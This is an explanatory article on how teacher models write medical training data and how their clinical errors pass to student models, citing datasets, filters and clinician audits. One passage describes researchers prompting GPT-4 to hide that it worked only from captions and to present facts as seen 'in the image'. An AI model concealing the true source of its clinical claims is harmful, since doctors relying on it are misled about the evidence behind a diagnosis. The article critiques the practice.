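# Medical training data written by stronger models: how clinical errors are inherited and what expert feedback can correct

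## Why medical models are trained on answers written by other models

A medical language model is a program that takes in text about health, such as a patient's question or a doctor's description of a case, and writes a reply. Clinicians and health companies use these models to support decisions, answer patients and draft notes. Developers usually start with a general language model, which has already learned grammar and a good deal of medicine from books and websites, and train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This further training is called fine-tuning. Most of the examples are instruction data, which are pairs of a request and an answer that teach the model how to respond.

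Doctors write some of these answers, but in many recent projects a stronger general model writes nearly all of them, and often the requests too. For *MeditronFO* (2026), by Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120b wrote the answers to all 533,888 training items. If the stronger model gets a clinical fact wrong, the mistake goes into the training set, and the new model may learn it.

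### One training item

The item below, from *MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), is about acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung failure in which fluid fills the air sacs.

| Part of the item | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Name a treatment commonly associated with ARDS that research has not proven effective | A medical exam question, which the model GPT-4o reworded |
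| Reasoning trace | Inhaled nitric oxide can improve oxygen levels for a while, but research indicates no gain in survival or long-term outcome | GPT-4o, with a database of medical facts as a guide |
| Answer | Inhaled nitric oxide | The exam's answer key |

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step explanation that a model writes before its final answer. The answer in the last row is also the item's reference label, which is the answer counted as correct. A reference label can come from a human or a model, and this one came from the people who set the exam.

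The teacher model in this example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A teacher model is the stronger model that writes questions, answers or explanations for use as training data, and a student model trains on that text. Wu and colleagues used several students with seven or eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Training a student to reproduce what a teacher produces is distillation. In one version the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. In a simpler version it sees only the words the teacher actually wrote, and the medical projects described here all work that way. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, give the quantity that their fine-tuning tries to make small:

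loss = −log π_θ(e, y | x)

Here x is the request, e the reasoning trace, y the final answer and θ the student's parameters. The expression π_θ(e, y | x) is the probability that the student, given the request, would write exactly that trace and answer. The logarithm of this probability is a sum with one term per word fragment. Training adjusts the parameters so that each fragment of the teacher's text becomes a little more likely given the text before it, whether or not the text is true.

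GPT-4o also wrote a worse trace for the same ARDS question. In an excerpt that Wu and colleagues reproduce from Chen and colleagues' dataset, GPT-4o's reasoning settles on early steroids as the "common yet not strongly effective" treatment. Wu and colleagues count this as a factual error, citing a 2024 American Thoracic Society guideline. Training on this passage pushes a student model toward the steroid claim as strongly as it would toward a correct one. If the student later repeats the claim to a doctor, that is an inherited error, a mistake learned from the teacher's output.

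The reference label helps in this case because the trace's answer, "steroids", does not match the label, "inhaled nitric oxide", which shows that the reasoning went wrong. The label would not help catch a false remark about steroids in a trace that ended on inhaled nitric oxide.

### Why developers turn to a teacher

Clinicians can write instruction data by hand. For MedAlign, a dataset from 2023, fifteen clinicians produced 983 instructions about patients' electronic records and wrote reference responses to 303 of them. MedAlign was built to test models, and a few hundred good items can be enough for that, but fine-tuning usually takes more. *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset* (Nazar, 2025), a tutorial for medical readers, puts the usual minimum at a few thousand to tens of thousands of examples. This is a rule of thumb, and *ReasonMed* (Sun, Qian and colleagues,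 2025) cites earlier work that reached excellent performance with only 1,000 high-quality examples, though its own medical dataset has 370,000 and was built with several teacher models.

Explanations written by a model are much cheaper than explanations written by clinicians. Wu and colleagues spent about $3,600 on GPT-4o and kept 32,682 items, or about 11 cents per item. A clinician who needed ten minutes for each explanation would spend some 5,400 hours on the same number, which is close to three years of full-time work. Experts who can check medical reasoning step by step are also scarce, which makes teacher-written traces attractive, as Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*. Even a diagnosis with no written explanation can require a meeting. They cite a study of cognitive diagnosis in which 298 of 635 cases required a conference call.

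Privacy is another reason to train on model-written answers. Hospital records contain enormous numbers of real cases, but developers have to remove names, addresses and other personal details before training on them. Nazar cites the American health-privacy act, HIPAA, and the European Union's general data protection law, the GDPR, as examples of relevant laws. Ethical guidelines may also require the patients' consent. A teacher model can generate cases without using real patients. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used hypothetical cases and no patient data in *MeditronFO*. Some projects combine hospital records with a model's writing. Nazar describes MIMIC-Instr, a set of 400,000 items drawn from a public database of hospital records, with most of the questions and answers paraphrased by the older model GPT-3.5.

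Exam questions are public and already marked, so they seem to avoid both difficulties. Two collections, MedQA (questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam) and MedMCQA (questions from Indian medical entrance exams), together offer 193,000 questions for training, but the only part of an answer they reliably supply is an option letter. With four options, a letter carries at most two bits of information. Jiang and colleagues call the final answer "a low-bandwidth target" and contrast it with the explanation, which covers symptoms, mechanisms and the diagnoses the writer has ruled out. A student model trained only on letters gets practice in choosing an option but not in writing an explanation that a doctor could follow. Developers therefore give the question to a teacher model and have it write the explanation.

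Training on a stronger model's answers works by the usual measure, benchmark accuracy. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family on a dataset built around 20,000 items with reasoning traces from GPT-4o. Its score on MedQA rose from 58.7 to 69.0 percent before they applied any other kind of training. The score counts only final answers, so the gain is evidence that the model picks the right option more often, but it doesn't measure the quality of the model's explanations.

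Developers have practical reasons to train a small student model rather than give doctors the teacher itself. A small model costs less to run, and a hospital can keep it on its own machines, so patient records never have to leave the building. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also want a clinical model whose training data and methods outsiders can audit from end to end, which neither proprietary models nor most downloadable ones allow.

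### Experts, models and mixtures

Nazar sorts instruction data into three categories by who writes it: experts, a model, or a mix of the two, in which a model expands a small set of examples from experts. *Refining medical large language models* (Alqahtani, 2025), a review of thirteen medical models, also has three categories, but its mixed category covers training items that a model writes from passages a program has retrieved from a trusted source, such as a psychiatric diagnostic manual.

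| Source of the data | Suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write everything | High-stakes tasks, such as clinical decisions and discharge instructions | Takes much time, money and specialist knowledge |
| A model writes everything | Exploratory work, early training and enlarging general medical sets | Can be repetitive or incomplete, and needs fact-checking |
| Experts write a seed set and a model expands it | Large sets in which clinicians choose the range of tasks | Nobody knows the best ratio of expert to model-written items |
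| A model writes from retrieved documents | Specialized or fast-changing fields, such as rare diseases and mental health | Depends on the quality of the documents |

The advice on suitable uses comes mostly from Alqahtani, who drew it from publications from 2022 to 2024. It is a reviewer's judgment and isn't based on an experiment that trains the same student model on each kind of data. Still, it makes economic sense that expert writing may be worth its price where a wrong sentence could hurt a patient, but probably isn't for a first attempt at a general medical assistant.

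The categories in the table overlap. GPT-4 generated the roughly 52,000 items in MedInstruct-52k from 167 tasks written by clinicians, or about 310 items per task. Nazar treats the dataset as the prime example of a mixture, while Alqahtani lists it as model-written. Both descriptions are fair, since the clinicians set the range of topics and difficulty and GPT-4 produced more than 99 percent of the items.

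For clinical errors, it is more useful to ask who wrote the answers. In *MeditronFO*, part of the data imitates cases that clinicians wrote, and four clinicians helped write the teacher model's instructions. For instance, they had the developers narrow a rule against "outdated" treatments because it could backfire in places with few resources. But the teacher model wrote every answer. Expert work on the questions makes a dataset more likely to cover the right cases, but it doesn't guarantee that the answers are correct.

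### Random and systematic errors

How much work it takes to catch a teacher model's mistake depends on how consistently the model makes it. Suppose a developer asks a teacher model nine times how to treat uncomplicated gonorrhea in an adult in the United States.

- Random error: eight answers give an injection of the antibiotic ceftriaxone, and one gives amoxicillin.
- Systematic error: all nine answers add a second antibiotic, azithromycin, which US guidance dropped from the standard treatment in 2020.

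A random error varies from one sample to the next, so a majority vote over repeated samples tends to remove it. If each answer has a one in five chance of being wrong, independently of the others, most of nine answers will be wrong only about 2 percent of the time. A systematic error is one the teacher makes consistently on a kind of case, so the answers are no longer independent and this calculation doesn't apply. If the error is recommending azithromycin, it would be as common in ninety samples as in nine, and a developer who takes agreement as a sign of quality would rate the item highly.

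To find a teacher model's systematic errors, a developer needs correct answers from outside that model. An exam's answer key provides them, at least for the final answer, because people decided what it should be. But as the teacher writes more of the data, answer keys cover less of it. In *MeditronFO*, questions from public exams have human labels. For the new multiple-choice questions, gpt-oss-120b wrote both the question and the label. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues then kept the items for which gpt-oss-120b reached that label at least once in eight new attempts. This filter removes items whose label the model never reproduces, but it would keep an outdated treatment that the model recommends every time. The open-ended questions have no label.

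When a stronger model supplies the labels, developers still need a way to limit that model's errors. One option is to use a still stronger teacher, which should have fewer mistakes to pass on. Another is an expert feedback loop, in which clinicians correct the items they read and developers use those corrections to change how they generate or select later training data.

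## How a teacher model writes medical training data, and where errors enter

Most projects that train on a teacher model's text produce it in roughly the same way. Developers collect seed material, have a model write new questions from it, and determine a reference label for the types of question that have one. A model then writes the answers, and the developers filter the items and train the student model on what is left. Each step can introduce a different kind of clinical error.

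| Step | What goes in | What comes out | An error that can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed material | Exam questions, clinicians' cases, guidelines, web pages | Examples or source texts for the model | Advice that a newer guideline has replaced |
| New questions | A few seeds and the developers' instructions | A new case or exam question | A case with two defensible answers, or none |
| Reference label | The question and its options | The option counted as correct | The wrong option |
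| Answer and trace | The question | The text that the student will imitate | A wrong dose, or a false reason for a right answer |
| Filtering | All the items | A smaller set | Loss of correct but difficult items |
| Fine-tuning | The remaining items | The student model | Any of the above, now as the student's own habit |

### AlpaCare: the weaker model writes the answers

AlpaCare, a medical model from 2023, was trained on MedInstruct-52k, the dataset built from 167 clinician-written tasks. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (*AlpaCare*, 2025) had a clinician vary these seed tasks by topic, point of view, format and difficulty. One easy task, written from a pharmacy student's point of view, is to sort penicillin, lamivudine and fluconazole into antibiotics, antivirals and antifungals. The researchers gave GPT-4 three random seed tasks at a time and had it write twelve more. They removed tasks whose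 wording overlapped too much with another's. GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, answered the remaining 52,000.

GPT-4 wrote the tasks, but the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the answers that the student would imitate, because using GPT-4 for them would have raised the cost from about $500 to $15,000. The prompt described GPT-3.5-turbo as a medical expert but gave it no textbook or guideline to consult, and GPT-4's tasks came without reference labels. The only automatic filter compared the wording of tasks, so it could remove repetitive tasks but not wrong answers.

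Zhang and colleagues had a clinician read 50 of the answers, and the clinician judged 49 correct. One error in 50 would mean about 1,000 wrong answers in the full set, but with a sample this small, the true error rate could be around 10 percent, or about 5,000 answers. Zhang and colleagues warn that using teacher models as a source of medical knowledge could put hallucinations (fluent but false statements) into the data.

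Training on the dataset made the assistant more useful. Three medical students compared AlpaCare's answers with those of another medical model of the same size, and preferred AlpaCare's for helpfulness on 69 percent of prompts and for correctness on 54 percent. But AlpaCare scored 35.5 percent on the MedQA exam questions, while Alpaca, a model trained in the same way on 52,000 general items, scored 35.7 percent. AlpaCare seems to have learned more from the medical data about how to respond to medical requests than about medicine.

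### LLaVA-Med: a teacher that could not see the images

Microsoft's LLaVA-Med answers questions about medical images. To train it, Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) took 60,000 image-caption pairs from research papers, including X-rays, CT scans and microscope slides. They gave a text-only version of GPT-4 each image's caption and, in some versions of the dataset, sentences from the paper that mentioned the image. GPT-4 then wrote a conversation between a user and an assistant as if it could see the image. The student trained on the image and the conversation.

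Li and colleagues also told GPT-4 to hide the source of its information by avoiding specific facts, dates and numbers that might reveal it was working from the caption, and by describing the information as being "in the image."

In one example, the caption describes a CT scan with a large, hollow lesion in the upper right lung and adds that this was the patient's primary malignant lesion. In the conversation GPT-4 wrote, the assistant places the lesion toward the back of the lobe, a detail from the body of the source paper, and calls it suggestive of cancer. Both statements may well be right, but the student model can't learn from this item whether the diagnosis follows from the image or from other tests.

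A teacher model that can't see the image can also attribute to it information that no image contains. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write reference answers for their own evaluation, again from captions, and in one it wrote that the image shows a chest X-ray from the second day of the patient's admission. In training data, a sentence like that would reward the student model for inventing a clinical history. GPT-4 also can't mention a second abnormality that the caption leaves out, so the student may learn to overlook such findings. And when GPT-4 adds a typical detail to a short caption, it can't check that detail against the image.

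Captions are still a reasonable source, since the people who wrote them had usually seen the image. LLaVA-Med also did well on questions that GPT-4 did not help write. After further training on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions from clinicians, it answered 84 percent of the closed questions correctly, compared with 65 percent for LLaVA, the general model it started from.

A later test seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Hallucination Benchmark in Medical Visual Question Answering* (Wu, Kim and Wu, 2024) tested several models on three kinds of trick question: nonsense questions, questions with the correct option replaced by "none of the above", and questions paired with an unrelated image. LLaVA-Med averaged 0.33 percent correct, and its general counterpart, LLaVA-v0-7B, averaged 0.77 percent.

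We can't learn much about hallucination from scores this low. LLaVA-Med answered about 8 of 2,359 questions correctly and LLaVA-v0-7B about 18, when random guessing would have produced hundreds of correct answers. The scores were low because Wu, Kim and Wu let each model produce only one token (a word or piece of a word) and marked anything other than an option letter as wrong. In an example they print, both models began with "The". On the nonsense questions, 538 of LLaVA-Med's 542 answers and 493 of LLaVA-v0-7B's were marked wrong for this reason. The nonsense questions also may not resemble the mistakes that doctors or patients make, because GPT-3.5-turbo wrote most of them.

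LLaVA-Med did worse, but the test mainly shows that neither model would reply with a letter. To find out whether the caption-only conversations caused hallucinations, researchers would need to train the same student twice, once on conversations from a teacher that sees only the captions and once on conversations from a teacher that sees the images. Newer projects try to tie the text more closely to the image. *ClinFusion* (2026) converts noisy captions from papers into detailed descriptions grounded in the image, and uses specialist tools to generate 1.1 million radiology-style reports for CT scans that had none. Such a teacher can see the scan, though it can still misread it.

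### MeditronFO from seed to training item

*MeditronFO* is a good example of the whole process because Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues published their prompts and counted the items at each step. They used three kinds of seed: existing medical questions, difficult hypothetical cases written by clinicians, and 14,192 clinical guidelines. Some of these documents are guidelines only in a loose sense. About half (7,216) came from the drug-information site Drugs.com, compared with 1,656 from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and 223 from the World Health Organization.

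The model, gpt-oss-120b, then wrote new questions. For exam-style questions and the clinicians' cases, each prompt contained five random examples and an instruction to write one more of the same type. For guidelines, each prompt contained one full document and an instruction to write ten multiple-choice cases that someone could answer from that document alone.

Writing ten questions from each guideline makes efficient use of good sources, but an error in one guideline can spread to all ten questions. For example, if a page still recommended adding azithromycin to ceftriaxone for uncomplicated gonorrhea, a model that followed it faithfully could write ten questions with the outdated treatment marked as correct.

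Even a current guideline can mislead if the training example doesn't mention it. The prompt required wrong options to be incorrect "based strictly on the provided guideline", and the rationale not to mention the guideline. A treatment that a British guideline rules out may be standard in a country with different drugs or different resistance patterns. The student model receives only the case and the answer, so it may learn to apply a local rule everywhere.

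The prompts also required a clear, detailed timeline in every case, partly because the clinicians who helped write them had asked for more context. The timeline makes a question answerable, but real patients often can't say when a symptom began. A student model trained on cases with complete timelines gets little practice in recognizing that an important fact is missing.

### Labels written by the question generator

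In two of the four sets in *MeditronFO* (the new exam-style questions and the guideline questions), gpt-oss-120b wrote each question and its reference label in the same response. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' published counts imply the following split for the final 533,888 items.

| Who supplied the reference label | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People, mostly exam setters | about 178,000 | 33% |
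| gpt-oss-120b | about 297,000 | 56% |
| Nobody (open-ended questions and cases) | about 59,000 | 11% |

For more than half of the dataset, then, the "correct" answer is the option gpt-oss-120b chose when it wrote the question. The guideline questions are better supported than the exam-style ones because the model had a document to work from. For the exam-style questions, it had only five examples and what it had learned in training.

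There is direct evidence that some of these labels, or the questions they belong to, are bad. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b failed to reach its own label on 7.7 percent of the new exam-style questions in any of eight new attempts, almost as often as it missed the human labels on existing questions (8.4 percent). On 6.3 percent of the new questions, every recorded attempt gave the same answer, which differed from the label. In those cases the label is wrong, the later attempts are wrong, or the question has more than one good answer.

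The developers dropped these items, so the remaining label errors are ones that gpt-oss-120b also makes, at least some of the time, when it answers the question from scratch. Counting disagreements cannot measure how many of these errors there are.

### Answers, filters and fine-tuning

Next, gpt-oss-120b wrote the text that student models would learn to reproduce. For items with a label, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used rejection sampling: they drew several answers and kept only those whose chosen option matched the reference label. An answer with a wrong dose in its explanation could therefore still be kept. There was no such check for the 59,000 items without a label.

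Filtering reduced the dataset from 600,361 items to 533,888. Most of the removed items (41,984) were questions for which the teacher, gpt-oss-120b, never reached the labeled answer. The rest were malformed or overlapped with test questions. This kind of filter adds no false statements, but it changes what the student can learn. More than 16,000 of the removed items were existing questions with human labels. Some of those labels may be wrong, but others must be correct where gpt-oss-120b is consistently mistaken, so the filter removes the questions that could have corrected its errors. Dropping them is understandable because the teacher never produced a suitable explanation for the student to copy. For the student to do better than its teacher on those questions, someone else would have to write the explanations.

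Fine-tuning the largest student, with 70 billion parameters, took about three hours on 64 processors for one pass through the data. The training text didn't indicate whether an answer was based on an exam key, a guideline or the teacher's memory, so it gave the student no basis for treating one as more reliable than another.

### MedPsy: ten million items and a separate answer writer

*MedPsy* (Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues, 2026) described a dataset almost twenty times as large, built to train two small models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, that can run on a phone or laptop. About 8.1 million of the dataset's questions came from an existing synthetic collection covering biology and medicine. Fleming-R1-32B, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, wrote another 2.1 million, four for each health-related web page.

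The prompt told Fleming-R1 to use the web passage only as inspiration for a topic and to ignore its details. This protects the questions from false claims on health websites, but it also means that any facts in the questions come from Fleming-R1's memory, whereas gpt-oss-120b had to stick to the guideline when it wrote its questions.

A much larger model, Baichuan-M3-235B, wrote every answer. Vitabile and colleagues gave it the question and the options but left out the letter that Fleming-R1 had marked as correct. This avoids having a model confirm its own label, but it also leaves the first stage of training without a reference label, so the training answers depend on Baichuan-M3 alone. If Fleming-R1 wrote a question with no correct option, Baichuan-M3 could still choose one of the four and justify it, and the student model would be trained on that wrong answer.

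Human answer keys come in near the end. A second round of fine-tuning used about 139,000 public exam questions, again with answers from Baichuan-M3. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 19,000 exam questions, far fewer than the earlier ten million. In this stage, the student tries each question repeatedly and is rewarded based on whether its final choice matches the key.

The recipe works very well by the usual measures. The 4-billion-parameter student averaged 70.5 percent on seven multiple-choice tests, about the same as MedGemma-27B, a Google medical model almost seven times its size. Writing the teacher's text took roughly 8,000 of the 8,250 processor-hours in the main run, so the choice of teacher is probably the most important decision in such a project.

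### How developers choose a teacher

Vitabile and colleagues reason that "the teacher's ceiling directly bounds the student's", so they looked for the teacher with the best test scores. Baichuan-M3 averaged 74.8 percent on the seven multiple-choice tests, ahead of gpt-oss-120b at 72.7 and Fleming-R1 at 72.6. Its lead was larger on HealthBench, where a model grades replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians.

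They then checked whether the advantage carried over to student models. They trained three copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same 170,000 questions, changing only the source of the answers.

| Who wrote the answers | Student's multiple-choice average | Student's HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Fleming-R1 | 63.4 | 59.5 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 63.0 | 71.0 |
| A mixture of both | 63.4 | 60.0 |

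The choice of teacher made little difference to exam scores but a large difference to open-ended replies, so a developer who looked only at exam scores would miss it. Mixing in the weaker teacher's answers removed nearly all of the benefit of using the stronger one.

The source of the eleven-point advantage is less clear. *Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026) trained its model partly by having another model grade replies against a checklist, which is close to how HealthBench works. Some of the advantage may therefore come from skill at writing replies that satisfy checklists. That skill is useful if the checklist covers the right things, but it is different from making fewer clinical errors.

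A student can also outscore its teacher. On PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, the teacher, Baichuan-M3, scored 73.3 and the finished 4-billion-parameter student scored 75.0. The student had scored 74.5 before its medical training, so it evidently kept an ability its teacher lacked.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with a second teacher, Qwen3.8-27B, by having it answer the *MeditronFO* questions. Qwen3.8 has less than a quarter as many parameters, yet it failed to reach the human label on 5.6 percent of questions, compared with 8.4 percent for gpt-oss-120b. The 70-billion-parameter student trained on Qwen3.8's answers scored 1.9 points lower than gpt-oss-120b's student on the multiple-choice average, mostly because of PubMedQA, but 1.2 points higher on HealthBench and 6.8 points higher on a test of following instructions. With an 8-billion-parameter student,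 the two teachers were level on the multiple-choice average. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues recommend gpt-oss-120b when medical test scores are the priority. They also preferred it because Qwen3.8's longer answers required 68 percent more training steps.

So a teacher that agrees more often with the exam setters doesn't necessarily produce a student that does. Two teachers with the same average score can also be wrong about different drugs. Neither project compared the candidate teachers by counting clinical errors in their answers, which would be the most relevant measure here.

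*SAGE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the large teacher with small models that run on local machines. These models generate the data from a few seeds, guided by MeSH, a public list of medical subject terms. Student models trained on this data outperformed those trained on data from conventional document-based methods. A subject list can steer a model toward a rare disease that it would otherwise neglect, but the treatment information still has to come from the model.

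### When a student becomes the next teacher

Baichuan-M3, the teacher model for MedPsy, was itself trained on text from other models. Its developers first trained several specialist models, including one for interviewing patients and one for giving health advice. They then trained a single model on examples the specialists wrote, and later used reinforcement learning to train it further while keeping its outputs close to those of the specialists. The finished model can serve as the starting point for new specialists, and the cycle can repeat.

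Another model also influenced the rewards. To discourage false statements, the Baichuan-M3 Team used a small model to split each reply into separate factual claims, and a search program to check them against medical sources. The small model had learned to do this from GPT-5. If it misses a claim, the search program doesn't check that claim. Errors can also enter through the memory that saves the program from searching for the same claim twice. The Baichuan-M3 Team acknowledges that this memory can treat two claims with slightly different doses as equivalent, and added a step to reduce the resulting noise. A wrong dose that got through could earn a reward in Baichuan-M3's training and later appear in the answers that MedPsy learned from. Nobody has traced a particular error along this route, and it would be hard to do so from MedPsy's data alone.

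The same fact-checking can also make later models in a long chain more accurate than the ones that taught them, because it brings in information from guidelines and other outside sources. The prospects are much worse without such information. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on real clinical text, had them write synthetic text, and trained the next generation only on the synthetic text. They started each generation from the same original model so that any decline would come from the data.

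After four generations of radiology reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 different words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sampled reports. In a separate collection of clinical notes, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 in the real text to 464 after one generation and 222 after four. Rare findings are easy to lose because a model that has seen few examples of them writes even fewer. The models also grew more confident in their own output as they got worse at predicting real notes.

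This setup was harsher than the ones behind MeditronFO or MedPsy because it had no stronger teacher, no answer key and, in the main experiment, no real text after the first generation. When He and colleagues mixed in real data and filtered for quality, the models kept much more of their diversity, but generating more synthetic text did not prevent the decline. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) similarly finds, through theory and experiments, that repeated training on model output can hold up as long as every round includes real data.

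What counts as "real data" in a medical instruction set is unclear. A third of the items in *MeditronFO* have a human label, which anchors the choice of option. But gpt-oss-120b wrote the explanations attached to those labels, and they make up nearly all of the text that the next model would learn to write.

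## What clinicians find when they check the teacher's work

A filter can confirm that a teacher model chose the expected option, but someone who knows the medicine usually has to read the explanation to find a wrong dose or an invented symptom. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had one clinician read 60 model-written items from an earlier version of *MeditronFO*, and the clinician rejected ten.

| Problem | Items out of 60 | 95% interval for the rate | The same interval applied to 500,000 items |
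|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6 (10.0%) | 5–20% | 25,000–100,000 |
| Unsafe recommendation | 4 (6.7%) | 3–16% | 15,000–80,000 |
| Invented information | 4 (6.7%) | 3–16% | 15,000–80,000 |
| Ambiguous question | 10 (16.7%) | 9–28% | 45,000–140,000 |
| Rejected | 10 (16.7%) | 9–28% | 45,000–140,000 |

An item can have more than one problem, and the ten ambiguous items may not be the same ten that the clinician rejected. Seven of the ambiguous questions were exam-style, and only two were guideline questions. These numbers are small, but a model plausibly writes clearer questions when it has a document to work from.

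The intervals are wide because 60 items is a small sample. If a dataset of 500,000 items had the same true rejection rate as the audited version, ten rejections in 60 would be compatible with a clinician rejecting 45,000 items or 140,000 in the full dataset. Narrowing the interval to about three percentage points either way would take roughly 600 items.

We can't apply these rates to the final *MeditronFO* dataset, even though it has about that many items. After the audit, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues regenerated truncated answers and dropped items whose answers never matched the label. This probably lowered the rejection rate, but nobody has repeated the audit to measure by how much. The audit also covered only model-written questions, while more than a third of the final items are existing questions from public datasets.

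The interval also doesn't account for disagreement between clinicians. It describes how much the result could change with a different 60 items, but a second clinician might have rejected different items from the same 60. Two model judges later flagged about a tenth of the items sampled from the final dataset, but each had detected only three of the six factual errors that the clinician found in the audited items.

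### When the model has a document to work from

We might expect a teacher model to make fewer mistakes when it can consult a patient's record instead of relying on memory. In *EHRNoteQA*, Kweon, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the discharge summaries of 1,000 patients. Doctors write these reports when a patient leaves the hospital. For each patient, GPT-4 wrote a question a doctor might ask, a correct answer and four wrong options. The result was a test set, but many training sets are made the same way.

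Three clinicians reviewed the items and removed 38 questions that were clinically unimportant or phrased in a way no doctor would use. Of the 962 questions they kept, they revised 206 (21 percent) because they were ambiguous, too detailed or padded with requests for unnecessary information. They also changed 338 answers (35 percent) and replaced about a quarter of the wrong options, usually because these were too easy to rule out.

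The 35 percent includes some answers that the clinicians had to rewrite to fit questions they had revised, so it is not an error rate. But even if all 206 revised questions needed a new answer, the clinicians must have changed at least 132 answers, or 14 percent, to questions they had left alone. According to Kweon and colleagues, the clinicians changed such answers because the answers were inaccurate or incomplete. So even with the record, GPT-4 sometimes misreported it or left out something important.

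Results were better on a narrower task, writing reports about heart and lung recordings. In *Language Models as Semantic Teachers* (2025), a pulmonologist compared 50 model-written reports with the structured data behind them. All 50 were clinically plausible, and none contradicted the data. This is good evidence that contradictions are uncommon, although the true rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. Six reports added details that the data did not support. Such details may be harmless in an individual report, but a student model trained on enough of them could learn to add unsupported details too.

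Errors can also survive in data that researchers use as a standard. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations. An automated auditor flagged 279 of its 1,047 reference labels as likely errors. Physicians agreed in all seven of the cases they reviewed, though seven are too few to confirm the other flags. The examples show that a precise number can come from a basic misreading. In one, GPT-4 seems to have confused hemoglobin, which carries oxygen in red blood cells, with albumin, a protein in the blood plasma, and extracted a physiologically impossible value. Another question called for correcting a sodium level for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low, so the best response would have been that the calculation did not apply.

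### Fluent discussions with weak evidence

In *SynDocDis*, Rubinstein and Matos (2026) had GPT-4 write nine discussions between doctors, based on anonymized details of real cancer and liver cases. Five practicing physicians scored each discussion from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, for a total of 45 ratings per criterion and 360 overall.

More than 98 percent of the physicians' ratings for clarity and use of medical terms were good or excellent, compared with 78 percent for clinical accuracy. A reader who judged these discussions by how professional they sounded would therefore have overestimated their accuracy. The physicians were least satisfied with the use of evidence, where 18 percent of ratings were below adequate, and some noted that the cited references were somewhat outdated.

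Only one of the five reviewers was an oncologist. The others were two intensive care specialists, a general surgeon and an ophthalmologist. In one of the real cases behind the project, the question was whether to give a PARP inhibitor, a drug that blocks DNA repair in tumor cells, to a man with pancreatic cancer and an inherited mutation in the ATM gene. The answer depends on which mutations the trials covered, and a doctor from another field could easily miss a mistake about that. The ratings also don't identify what was wrong, so a developer couldn't use them to correct the text without further review.

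### Descriptions of medical images

GPT-4o can process images, unlike the text-only teacher behind LLaVA-Med. In *Hallucination-Aware Multimodal Benchmark for Gastrointestinal Image Analysis with Large Vision-Language Models*, Khanal, Pokhrel and colleagues (2025) used it to describe 1,816 endoscopy images, taken by a camera inside the digestive tract. The prompt covered twelve questions about details such as the part of the body, the number of polyps (small growths) and any bleeding. Four gastroenterologists then marked each sentence in the descriptions as accurate or hallucinated, and corrected the inaccurate ones.

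Only 30.4 percent of GPT-4o's descriptions were fully correct. Another 67.8 percent mixed accurate and hallucinated sentences, and in 1.7 percent every sentence was wrong. In a separate test, Khanal and colleagues compared the model's descriptions with the corrected text question by question, and it scored about 86 percent on the test images. The two results are compatible because each description contained twelve answers, any of which could be wrong. If each answer had a one in ten chance of being wrong, independently of the others, only 28 percent of descriptions would be free of errors.

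Several of the same researchers later repeated the process in Nepal. Oli, Acharya and colleagues (2026) call their endoscopy dataset *SAGE*, but it is unrelated to the data-generation method of the same name. It contains 1,300 images from 290 patients. Two medical experts marked the hallucinated passages in GPT-4o's descriptions and wrote corrections, and three senior gastroenterologists reviewed their work. The marked passages are public, but Oli and colleagues don't report what share of the descriptions contained one. The 2025 rate can't substitute for it because those images came from Norway, and hospitals differ in their equipment, their patients' diseases and how well they prepare the bowel.

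Oli and colleagues had three experts independently annotate 100 images to measure how much they agreed. Agreement was 0.76 for the number of polyps but only 0.51 for anatomical landmarks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some apparent hallucinations about landmarks may therefore be cases on which experts would disagree.

They also tested five newer models on the Nepalese images, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. An automatic score measured how closely each model's description agreed with the experts' version. Gemma 4 31B scored highest overall, averaging 0.73. But all five models scored between 0.23 and 0.41 on landmarks, and the lowest score on abnormalities was 0.23. A developer who replaced GPT-4o with one of these models might get better descriptions of infections, where some scores reached 0.96, but would probably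 still get many wrong landmarks. Disagreement among the experts could partly explain the low landmark scores, but probably not entirely.

### Flawed explanations behind correct answers

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known audit of explanations for image questions. It tested GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could process images, on 207 multiple-choice questions from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason its way to an answer. A physician from the relevant specialty then judged each part against the journal's explanation.

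GPT-4V chose the right option on 169 questions, or 81.6 percent, compared with 77.8 percent for the physicians working without references. But the reviewers found flaws in the explanations for 60 of those 169 correct answers (35.5 percent). The image description was flawed in 27.2 percent of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4 percent and the medical knowledge in 8.9 percent. A developer who used these answers as training data and checked only the final choice would have kept all 60 flawed explanations.

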